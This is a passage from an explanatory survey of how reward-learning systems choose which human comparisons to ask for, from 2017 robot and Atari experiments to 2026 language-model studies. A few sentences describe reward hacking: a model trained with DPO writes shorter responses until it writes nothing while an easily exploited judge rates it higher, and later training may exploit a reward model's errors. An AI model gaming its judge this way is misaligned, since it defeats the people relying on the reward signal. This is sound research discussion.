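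Rationales also let a second person check the first person's labels. In one example, a worker judging pages about dog adoption marked a page as definitely not relevant, but copied a passage about dogs in need of a home as the rationale. A reviewer saw from the passage that the label was a slip and corrected it. In another, the worker marked a site that listed dogs for adoption as definitely relevant. The reviewer lowered this to probably relevant because the organisation was in Australia and the person searching was likely in the United States, although the search request did not mention a country. With only the two labels, a learner could not have distinguished the mistake from the difference of opinion.

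## How did reward-learning systems choose which comparisons to ask about?

A comparison query asks a person which of two behaviours or texts is better, as when Koppol and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two spacecraft flights. Developers can use the answers to train a reward model, which scores behaviour, and then use reinforcement learning to train another system to earn high scores from it. People can use comparisons to teach behaviour that they would recognise but could not demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip this way. They also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent numerical scores.

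A person choosing between two clips provides at most one bit of information, and a system in training produces far more behaviour than anyone could watch. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of it. Which clips people compared could therefore matter a great deal, and researchers tried several rules for selecting them.

### From choices to a reward model

A reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip, based on what the system observed and what it did. Christiano and colleagues add up these scores to get a total for each clip, R₁ and R₂, and assume that a person prefers the first clip with probability

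P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is a logistic model, so P depends only on the difference between the totals. P is 0.5 if the totals are equal, 0.73 if the first clip's total is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. People don't have to score individual moments. If they keep choosing clips in which the robot moves to the right, the model can fit their choices only by giving higher scores to moving right.

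The formula also assumes that a person chooses almost at random between similar clips and is almost never wrong when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues thought that people also make occasional slips however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. The probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. If someone presses the wrong key on a pair whose totals differ by 10, the penalty under the original formula is about 10, and training would distort the model's scores considerably to reduce it. With the allowance for slips, the penalty is about 3.

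### Showing the most promising behaviour

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* to train robots in swarms, where an expert can judge the robots' behaviour but can hardly demonstrate it or write down a reward for it. The learner shows the expert one new behaviour at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The learner describes a behaviour by the share of time the robot spends in each of many situations, identified from its sensor and motor readings. A behaviour's value is a weighted sum of these shares. The weights are unknown, but each answer from the expert rules out some sets of weights, and the sets that still fit make up the version space.

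The learner then shows the behaviour u that maximises

E[ max(w·u, w·u*) ]

where u* is the best behaviour so far, w·u is the value of u under the weights w, and E is the average over the version space. The quantity is the expected value of whichever behaviour the expert ends up preferring. Suppose that the best behaviour so far is worth 5 under all the remaining weights. One candidate is worth 6 under half of them and 4 under the other half, so its score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. Another is worth 10 under a fifth of the weights and nothing under the rest, so its score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Query by committee would prefer the first candidate because it splits the version space in half. APRIL shows the second, because Akrour and colleagues want a good behaviour quickly and care about accurate weights only as a means to it.

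Averaging over the whole version space would take too much computation, so APRIL replaces each side of the split with one representative set of weights. Akrour and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. On both, it needed about 15 rankings to match a method that learns from an expert's demonstration.

A program supplied these rankings. It ranked treatments, for example, by the sum of tumour size and toxicity after a year, with the lowest first. Akrour and colleagues expected a real expert's rankings to be noisy, but assumed that some set of weights would always fit them all, because there are few rankings and many weights. Even so, a wrong ranking can exclude the correct weights, just as one wrong label excluded the true hypothesis about the fruit. The researchers left the effect of such mistakes to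 later work.

### Changing the learner's beliefs

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the expert compare two short clips that begin in the same situation, because they thought clips would be easier to assess than complete performances (*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*). They assumed that the expert has a target way of behaving in mind and prefers the clip closer to it. The probability of choosing a clip follows an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, so the expert can err when the clips are hard to tell apart.

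Wilson and colleagues tried two selection rules. Under one, query by disagreement, the system draws a starting situation and two policies (ways of choosing actions) that are plausible given the answers so far. It asks the expert to compare the resulting clips only if they would differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is high enough that, if one of the policies were the expert's target, the expert would pick its clip roughly 95 per cent of the time. The rule therefore accounts for the answerer as well as the learner, because it avoids pairs that people would find hard to judge.

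Their other rule, expected belief change, generates a set of candidate pairs and picks the one that maximises

Σ_y P(y) ∫ |P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, y)| dθ

Here θ is a possible target policy, D is the set of answers so far, and y is the answer to the new question. The integral measures how far the learner's beliefs about the target would shift after a given answer, and the sum averages over the two possible answers.

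Expected belief change made a large difference on the hill-climbing car, where 50 queries chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. Random pairs on this task were often almost indistinguishable, because many policies make the car do nearly the same thing. On two other tasks, swinging up a two-jointed robot and balancing a bicycle, both rules were only slightly better than random querying. The robot task left little room for improvement, since 25 random queries were enough.

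A program, not a person, answered these queries too. It compared the clips with a target policy and made random mistakes of exactly the kind the learner's model assumed. The experiments therefore tested the selection rules with a correct model of the answerer, and real people's mistakes may not fit that model.

### Removing candidate rewards

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built a system to learn how a person wants a simulated car to drive. They scored driving as a weighted sum of five features: keeping away from the edge of the road, staying in lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding collisions. The system had to learn the weight a person gives each feature. It asked the person to compare the pair of drives that would rule out as much as possible of the space of candidate weights.

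The learner does not know which drive the person will choose, so it judges each pair by the less helpful answer. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) explains the rule as maximising the minimum volume that an answer can remove. If 80 per cent of the candidate weights favour one drive and 20 per cent the other, the less helpful answer removes only 20 per cent. A pair that splits the candidates evenly removes half whichever drive the person chooses, like the question about the fourth photograph of fruit. Because people make mistakes, an answer lowers the weight of the candidates it contradicts but does not eliminate them. The problem is also submodular, according to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which means that a question never removes more late in the process than it would have removed earlier. Sadigh and colleagues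 could therefore bound the number of questions the learner needs.

Their learner constructs both drives from scratch, within the limits of what a car can physically do. Lang and Baum's network also generated its own questions, and it produced blurs that people could not read. Volume removal can also produce questions that are hard to answer. According to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library of these methods, the rule often presents two very similar trajectories.

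Suppose the learner updates its beliefs with the logistic formula, and let p be the average probability, over all candidates, that the person chooses the first drive. If they do, the candidates lose a share 1 − p of their total weight, and if they choose the second, the candidates lose a share p. The question's score is the smaller of these two shares, which is largest when p is 0.5. Two identical drives have a probability of 0.5 under every candidate, so they get the highest possible score. But every candidate then loses exactly half its weight whichever drive the person chooses, so the learner learns nothing about which candidate is right. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tests a replacement rule based on information gain, partly in the hope that its questions will be easier to answer.

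Sadigh and colleagues first tested their learner on an ideal simulated user who knew the true weights. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Sadigh reports that the learner got closer to those weights than a version that picked from a fixed set of drives. It also beat a "non-active" version, which drew two candidate sets of weights from the learner's current beliefs and showed the best drive under each. The non-active version is a stronger baseline than random selection because it made some use of earlier answers and resembles Wilson's query by disagreement without the threshold.

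Real people then answered ten queries each. They tended to prefer driving based on their own answers to driving based on altered weights, but most of them had very similar weights by the end. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the limited features and simulator. Everyone also started from the same reference weights, and ten answers may not have been enough to move far from them. The study showed that people can answer such questions, but it did not test whether the questions were well chosen, because it did not compare selection rules.

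### Disagreement between reward models

Neural networks have too many weights for a system to track all their plausible values, so Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks as reward models. Each learned from a different random sample of the same answers, drawn with replacement, so the three differed somewhat. For each candidate pair of clips, every model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first one. The system asked about the pairs for which these predictions varied most.

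Imagine two pairs that the ensemble, on average, finds equally uncertain.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Entropy of the average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.107 |
| Pair B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling applied to the average cannot choose between the two pairs, because both have the maximum entropy. Volume removal with the logistic formula would also score them equally if the three models were the candidates. Ensemble disagreement picks pair A, and an answer about pair A is more useful. If each model is equally likely to be right beforehand and the person prefers the first clip in pair A, the probabilities that models 1, 2 and 3 are right become 60, 33 and 7 per cent. After an answer about pair B, they are still a third each. Pair B might show two clips of a robot lying on the ground, which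 all three models have learned to rate as equally bad.

Under the same rule, the system would also stop asking about the joke that 60 per cent of people find offensive, because the variance of the models' predictions is zero once they all predict 0.6.

As with uncertainty sampling, though, the system may pick a question that confuses people too. The models can also all agree on a wrong answer, and the system would then have no reason to ask. This is quite possible for three networks of the same design that learned from overlapping answers. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation, and it made learning worse on some of their tasks. They would rather have chosen queries by the expected value of the information, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do.

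### The 2017 method step by step

Three processes ran at the same time. An agent practised a task, learning to earn a high average score from the three reward models. The system cut pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent some of the pairs to people to compare. It also kept retraining the reward models on the answers, so the agent learned from scores that might later change.

Contractors compared two clips side by side, each one to two seconds long. Christiano and colleagues had found that people took a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips, while for longer clips the time they needed grew in proportion to the length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips that followed this second pattern. Longer clips taught the models more per clip but less per frame.

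People pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie, and the down key for "can't tell". The system recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pushes the two totals towards each other. It threw away the "can't tell" answers. The instructions for the Atari video games asked people to play the game for five minutes beforehand, to judge only what they saw in the clips, and to use "can't tell" as little as possible. People took three to five seconds on average to answer.

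The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the 10% with the highest variance. It asked a large share of its questions early, before the agent had learned anything, and then asked them less often.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour | A quarter of the total | 500 |
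| Rate of questions after T frames, compared with the start | 2 million / (T + 2 million) | About 5 million / (T + 5 million) |
| Answers from people | 700 | 5,500 |
| Answers from a simulated oracle | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 3,300 and 5,500 |

By this formula, the rate for the robots falls to half its starting value after two million frames and to a quarter after six million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start, but they also needed answers about the new situations that the agent reached as it improved. The counts of simulated answers for the Atari games are less certain than the others, because the paper's description of that experiment repeats the robot figures, while its results and later tests use the numbers in the table.

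For behaviours that no existing reward described, the researchers answered the questions themselves. The backflip took 900 answers and less than an hour.

### People compared with a simulated oracle

The simulated oracle always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, people's answers ranged from half as useful as the oracle's to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful. On most of the games, people's answers were about as good as the oracle's or slightly worse, and the agent often learned about as much from 5,500 human answers as from about 3,300 simulated ones. Each result with people comes from a single run, while the oracle's results are averages of three or five runs. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers answered instead of the contractors.

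Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's answers were less useful than a simulated oracle's because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run differed from one another, and they worked at an uneven pace. When answers arrive in bursts, too many of them concern the same stage of the agent's learning. One contractor strayed from the schedule for the hopping robot, and the agent's progress became irregular. A simulated oracle avoids this problem because it answers at once.

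The agent never learned to pass the first level of the game Qbert from human answers. The researchers think people may have found short clips of the game confusing. Selecting clips by ensemble disagreement does not screen out confusing ones, because the disagreement depends only on the reward models' predictions.

### Which oracle assumptions survived

The systems differed in how far they departed from the perfect answerer of active learning theory.

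| Assumption | Akrour and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Sadigh and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person always answers | Kept | Kept | Kept | Relaxed: people could choose "tie" or "can't tell" |
| The person is right, or errs at random | Kept: some set of weights fits every ranking | Relaxed: more mistakes on similar clips | Relaxed: an answer lowers the weight of candidates without eliminating them | Relaxed: more mistakes on similar clips, plus 10% random answers |
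| Every question costs the same | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept when choosing pairs, though answer times influenced the clip length |

None of the systems accounted for people changing over time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10 per cent of the time from the first comparison to the last, although the robot tasks alone involved several hundred in a row. Their selection rule also ignored the chance that a person would press "can't tell", and the system did not learn to stop asking questions that people declined to answer.

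Cost may have mattered less in reward learning than in the annotation projects. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. A selection rule that halved the number of answers would have saved $18. They concluded that reducing the number of questions further was already bringing diminishing returns. The savings would be larger for answers that take minutes or require an expert.

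All four systems also assumed that the person had nothing to add to the choice of which comparisons to ask about. In the 2017 experiments, much of what people knew about a task reached the system through the written instructions. The instructions for a four-legged robot told contractors to put standing upright ahead of moving fast, and on this task the agent learned considerably more from human answers than from simulated ones. In the driving game Enduro, contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for overtaking. The agent learned the game better from their answers than a standard method did from the score. Sophie's trainers had also rewarded steps towards a goal, but her learning program misinterpreted those rewards. The 2017 reward model could use this kind of guidance because the contractors gave it by choosing between clips.

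## Did comparisons chosen by uncertainty teach more than random ones?

In simulated robot tasks, comparisons chosen by a reward model's uncertainty have usually improved it more than random ones, though not on every task. With language models, the two most detailed tests showed no consistent gain. In a fair test, the researcher trains the same system twice on the same number of answers and changes only how it picks its questions. Random querying is a strong baseline because it needs no extra computation and covers the whole range of behaviour.

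### Simulated robots and Atari games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested this on their own system by keeping its three reward models but picking pairs of clips at random instead of by how much the models disagreed. A simulated oracle supplied 700 answers per run on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. On some tasks the system learned better from the random pairs. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise the same results as showing that choosing pairs by disagreement improved learning on about three quarters of the tasks.

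The 2017 paper shows the differences as learning curves, averaged over five runs for the robots and three for the games. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so some of the wins on both sides are probably due to chance.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried ensemble disagreement and dropped it. They found that it was no better than random querying and slowed updates to their reward model. They report this in their method description without figures, so it is hard to say how firm the result is. They still thought that choosing clips by uncertainty would be ideal, but wanted better estimates of uncertainty.

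Giving people better material to compare made a much clearer difference. Ibarz and colleagues first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player, then trained it on up to 6,800 comparisons per game, mostly from a simulated oracle. In Qbert, an agent that had seen the recordings did better with 1,100 comparisons than one without them did with 6,800. In two other games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. A selection rule can only choose among clips the agent has produced, so if the agent never gets past the opening of a game, no choice of clips can teach it what to do next.

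*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for reward learning with imperfect simulated teachers. Each teacher has only one flaw, to keep the effects separate.

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses by the logistic formula, so it often errs on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, whatever the pair |
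| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two rewards are similar |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the later moments of a clip |

The myopic teacher multiplies the weight of each step by 0.9 for every later step in the clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65 per cent of the total weight.

Lee and colleagues compared selection rules for teaching a four-legged robot to walk, with 1,000 or 2,000 answers and ten runs of each. Ensemble disagreement and uncertainty sampling with a single model both did better than random querying. A rule that chose clips as different from one another as possible did no better than random querying and took longer to compute. This is the clearest evidence for choosing by uncertainty, but it comes from one task with one robot.

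In the same experiment, when the simulated teacher could call ties, the robot learned more with the uncertainty-based rules, even though they produced more ties than the other rules. Lee and colleagues think the uncertain pairs were informative enough to make up for the extra ties. The robot also learned more from teachers that could skip a question or call a tie than from the oracle, which always chose a clip. However, the simulated teacher knows both rewards exactly and calls a tie only when they are close. A person shown the same clips may guess instead.

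Wrong answers did more damage. The two learning algorithms in the benchmark often performed poorly with the stochastic teacher and the one that made mistakes. Lee and colleagues also trained the reward models with an allowance for mistakes like the one from 2017. The allowance assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the difficulty of the pair, which was true of the teacher that made mistakes, but it barely helped on a two-legged walking task.

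The benefit of choosing comparisons by uncertainty may depend on how many answers the system already has. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports an experiment with a simulated running robot in which the system started with 25, 50 or 100 comparisons and then asked for ten more per round. Choosing comparisons by disagreement within an ensemble of models beat random choice in all three cases, but by the widest margin with 50. The paper's explanation is that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements are informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without further selection.

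More recent work on simulated control tasks shows a similar pattern. *LEMUR* (2026) drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept the most uncertain ones. This gave a modest gain over random querying, but the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more. Longer clips take longer to watch, though, so part of their advantage would disappear if the budget were in minutes instead of questions.

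### How developers picked comparisons for language models

The early projects that trained language models on human comparisons did not choose those comparisons by uncertainty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) drew prompts at random and had the model write four responses to each. Workers hired through Scale AI picked the best one. The researchers used four responses instead of two to get more information from the effort each worker spent reading a prompt.

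The researchers trained models to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise posts and news articles. For the style tasks, they compared a model trained on 5,000 human answers with one trained on 20,000. People preferred the model trained on fewer answers 48 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 47 per cent for descriptiveness. Since 15,000 more answers to random questions made no visible difference, choosing the original 5,000 questions more cleverly couldn't have improved the result much. At best, it could have reached the same quality with fewer than 5,000.

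The summarisation system in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) sent pairs of summaries to people in batches. The summaries came from the current model, the initial model, other baselines and the people who had written the original posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) counts the pairings in the 92,858 comparisons of the published training data. About 47 per cent were between two summaries by the same system. The most common pairing, almost a fifth of the total, was a human-written summary against one from a model trained to imitate such summaries.

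Some system names in this list appear to mean the best of eight or more summaries according to an earlier reward model. If so, people saw those summaries because the model rated them highest, which is closer to how Akrour and colleagues picked robot behaviours than to uncertainty sampling.

Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier project that had fine-tuned a language model and actively chosen the comparisons for people to make. Yet choosing comparisons well could save more labor than in 2017. They assumed that comparing two summaries takes about five minutes, so 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Halving the number of comparisons would save about two years.

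### A test on stored human answers

Gleave and Irving tested selection on the summarisation data, using answers that people had already given and a program revealed on request. Their reward model started from a language model with 417 million parameters. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that a selection rule rated most informative, until it had 4,096 answers.

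They tried uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and Thompson sampling, which picks a random member of the ensemble and then the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward. Over five runs of each, none was clearly better than random querying. The same was true with only 1,024 answers, and when they tested the reward models on news articles instead of posts.

Even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, the same reward model agreed with people on only about 62 per cent of the test pairs, give or take 3 points, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Training on 4,096 better-chosen comparisons could therefore hardly have raised agreement by more than a few points over training on random ones, and five runs could easily miss a gain of that size.

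Gleave and Irving tested one of several possible explanations for the result, that the ensemble's disagreement was a poor guide to the reward model's errors. They trained a model on the full set of comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with answers drawn from those predictions, and checked whether the ensembles disagreed most on the pairs where they were furthest from the truth.

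Disagreement among the reward models predicted their errors only weakly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 for an ensemble of three, the size that Christiano and colleagues had used. The best result was 0.36, for an ensemble of 42, which means that disagreement explained about 13 per cent of the variation in error. The models' probabilities were fairly accurate, and predictions made with 70 per cent confidence were right roughly 70 per cent of the time, but the models' disagreements were a poor indication of which answers would correct them.

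Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained language model. The 2017 reward models and those in B-Pref were small networks trained for the task, so their members could differ more. This would explain why disagreement worked better on robots than on text, although nobody has compared the two kinds of ensemble on the same task. Gleave and Irving propose either pre-training the language models separately, which would cost far more, or approximating ensembles of thousands of members with little compute.

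### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on newer language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making it more likely to write the response a judge preferred and less likely to write the other. At each step, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, the selection rule picked pairs, and a judge chose between the responses in each pair. The judges were three existing reward models and versions of GPT-5 rather than people.

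The active rule used by Oh and colleagues first keeps the prompts to which the language model's responses are least predictable. Among those, it keeps the pairs whose two responses differ most in the score implied by the language model itself. This second stage is the reverse of uncertainty sampling, because it favours pairs whose order the model predicts most confidently. The results therefore don't show how a rule that picks close pairs would have performed. In *CoAct* (2026), which also studies how to select comparisons for DPO, the corresponding baseline keeps the pairs whose order the model predicts least confidently, although both works credit their rule to the same 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues.

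The table gives their results for training models to avoid harmful responses. Each cell shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's, first for training on random pairs and then for training on chosen ones. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 73.7 / 96.5% | 97.9 / 96.7% | 78.9 / 97.4% |
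| Beaver (safety reward model) | 86.3 / 87.5% | 60.2 / 60.5% | 54.9 / 75.9% |
| Skywork (strong reward model) | 77.1 / 72.7% | 60.9 / 61.5% | 73.6 / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5% | 85.1 / 66.4% | 68.5 / 65.1% |

Pairs chosen by uncertainty did better than random pairs in six of the twelve cells. With the two strongest judges, random pairs did better in five of six cells, once by almost 19 points. The large gains for chosen pairs, of 18 to 23 points, all came with the DeBERTa and Beaver judges. Oh and colleagues write that selection never produced meaningful gains in these preference rates. That is hard to reconcile with their figures for Gemma, though the runs in those cells varied so much that three are too few to settle the matter.

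The preference rates are also suspect with the weaker judges. In one series of runs, Gemma's responses got shorter until it wrote nothing, while the Beaver judge's preference rate for it rose above 70 per cent. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured general ability on seven standard tests. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma lost 9.6 percentage points on average when it learned from random pairs and nothing when it learned from chosen ones. The spread between runs suggests that one of the three runs on random pairs lost about 28 points and the other two almost none. Similar losses appeared in two more cells with the DeBERTa judge, so chance is a less likely explanation than for a single cell. Selection may protect a model from collapse when the judge is easy to exploit, even if it doesn't otherwise make the model better.

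Oh and colleagues also argue that selection isn't worth the extra computing time. One round of picking pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without. This is a good argument when a model supplies the answers. But if a person needs five minutes for one comparison, as Gleave and Irving assumed, the extra computing for a whole round takes less time than a single answer, so a selection rule that saved even a few human answers per round could save time overall.

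*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its new uncertainty-based rule consistently beat existing rules on the accuracy of the reward model and on the quality of the response that the reward model picks from several candidates. Both measures test the reward model, while Oh and colleagues judged the finished language model. Both results may be correct, because a better reward model may not lead to a better language model, particularly if later training exploits the reward model's remaining errors.

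*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates uncertainty without training many large models. It runs each response through one large language model that stays fixed, and trains an ensemble of small networks that each turn the result into a score. The average score is the estimated reward, and the spread is the uncertainty. If the scores for a response average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the system allows two standard deviations either way, the reward could lie anywhere from 1 to 3. If Gleave and Irving are right about why their ensembles failed, though, these small networks could be even more alike, because they share a single fixed language model.

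*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends a pair to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain, and uses the verdict immediately for training. The reward model itself doesn't learn from these verdicts, though the paper describes adding them to its training data as a natural extension.

### Why selection may gain so little

Poor estimates of uncertainty are the best-tested explanation for the failures in language, but the chosen questions may also be unrepresentative. If a rule keeps picking unusual texts, the reward model learns a lot about them and little about the texts it will mostly have to score. The first stage of the rule that Oh and colleagues used may have this problem. Their formula, as written, adds up the unpredictability of every word in a response, so a 200-word response scores about four times as high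 as a 50-word one if the model is equally sure of each word. Clancy and colleagues had found the same bias towards long sentences.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing prompts on which several judges disagree with a random set of the same size, and with other sets that match the chosen prompts on particular properties. One set matches their initial scores, to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of picking hard prompts. The paper warns that prompts with high disagreement may produce longer responses, which are also more likely to be cut off by the length limit. Its pilot included only the comparison with random prompts.

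The timing of the questions may also matter. Answers collected before training starts concern behaviour that the agent later leaves behind. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their answers at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting answers as their summariser improved. In 71 per cent of comparisons, people preferred its summaries to those of a version trained only on early answers. In their style tasks, the timing made no difference.

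These experiments show that fresh questions can matter, but random questions can be fresh too. When a system picks a large batch of pairs by uncertainty, the pairs may all be uncertain for the same reason, so the first answer might leave the others with little to add. This could have happened in B-Pref, where the system picked 100 or 200 pairs at a time for the four-legged robot. But Lee and colleagues also tested rules that first found uncertain pairs and then chose a varied set among them, and these did no better than uncertainty alone. Old questions can't explain the results of Oh and colleagues either, since their system picked new pairs from the current model at every step.

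There may also be little to gain over random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already have most of the knowledge they need and only have to adjust their style, so almost any sample of comparisons will do. The style tasks from 2019 fit this idea. Gleave and Irving proposed a test of it but did not run it. The test would pick the comparisons that most improve accuracy on held-out data, which requires knowing the answers in advance, and measure how much better they do than random ones. If even this rule gained little, there would be no point in searching for a better one.

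People's mistakes on close pairs are harder to assess. Ziegler and colleagues found that they agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60 per cent of the time, and that the hired workers agreed with them on 46 per cent of the summaries and 38 per cent of the cheerful continuations. If one of the four texts is always the best and mistakes fall evenly on the other three, the researchers picked the best text about 76 per cent of the time, and the workers about 56 per cent for summaries and 44 per cent for cheerful continuations. Some of the disagreement was surely a difference of taste, so these figures understate their accuracy.

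Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to similar texts, which were common because the same model wrote all four. Even randomly chosen comparisons of a language model's output are therefore hard for people. Choosing them by uncertainty would probably select even harder ones, and the answers could then carry less information about which text is better, as in the earlier calculation of information under human error.

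Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed in their experiment because it picked pairs on which people's choices were close to random. Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement should avoid this problem, but it failed too, so noisy answers can't be the whole explanation. Their data were also limited because the original project had no rule for sending people hard pairs to compare.

Programs supplied the answers in the 2017 ablation, B-Pref and the experiments of Oh and colleagues. Neither these tests nor Gleave and Irving's gave one group of people comparisons chosen by uncertainty and another group random ones. They can't show whether people make more mistakes on the chosen comparisons, take longer over them or decline more of them.

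## Can a learner ask questions that suit the person answering?

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) had people answer comparisons that a learner had picked under two selection rules, and asked them after each one how easy it was. One rule accounted for both what the learner would gain and how well a person could answer. Other researchers have changed the order of the questions, the information shown with them, the answers people may give and when the learner asks. They tested most of these changes on real people, though in small studies. The evidence that a "tie" answer helps a learner, and that a learner can determine when to stop asking, comes from simulated users.

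### Comparisons that people can tell apart

In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a household robot is learning how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. If it tries to halve the possibilities, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. An accurate answer would rule out half the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds.

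Volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used for simulated cars, does not prevent such questions, because it gives two identical options its highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is also true when the learner shows more than two options. They concluded that the rule had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually got stuck on another pair, which happened to be more informative.

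They replaced it with a rule that maximises information gain:

I = H(q) − E_ω[ H(q | ω) ]

Here q is the person's answer, ω is one candidate for what the person wants, H is entropy, and E_ω is the average over the candidates. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say, and the second measures how unsure the person would be. The earlier calculation of what a doubtful answer is worth used the same subtraction with a fixed error rate, but here the error rate depends on how close the two options are.

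In this example, suppose that a person's reward falls by one point for each metre per second between a speed and their favourite, and that they choose by the logistic formula.

| | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 2 or 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's uncertainty, on average | 0.993 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Information gain | 0.007 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

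The pairs 4.9 versus 5.1 and 2 versus 8 metres per second both split the range at 5, so volume removal gives them the same score. But someone whose favourite speed is 9 would choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55 per cent of the time, and 8 over 2 more than 99 per cent. The second pair is still hard for someone whose favourite is close to 5. Ensemble disagreement, the rule from 2017, would also tend to avoid the first pair.

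In simulations of four tasks with 100 simulated users, the learner found the true weights faster with information gain than with volume removal. Users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially at the start. But they gave only slightly more wrong answers to random questions, which suggests that much of the improvement came from fixing a fault in volume removal that random questioning doesn't have.

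In the study with real people, 15 participants judged a simulated car and a simulated machine that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the two options apart when answering those questions, significantly so for the car and the tossing machine. After those two tasks, people watched one behaviour based on each rule's questions, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

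This is good evidence from real people that the selection rule affects how hard the questions are, and that a learner doesn't necessarily learn less from easier questions. But the study included no randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show that information gain would beat random querying with people. Participants also ranked the task's features before they began, to help them answer consistently, which users would not normally do.

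The rule treats a question as hard only if the two options are worth nearly the same to the person. Clips can be hard to judge for other reasons, as the short Qbert clips may have been. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the person, and would like to fit that model to each user.

### Ties and skipped questions

A learner can also let people say that two options are about equal, like the film-site users who asked for a "Maybe" button. Bıyık and colleagues model this answer with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two options, then

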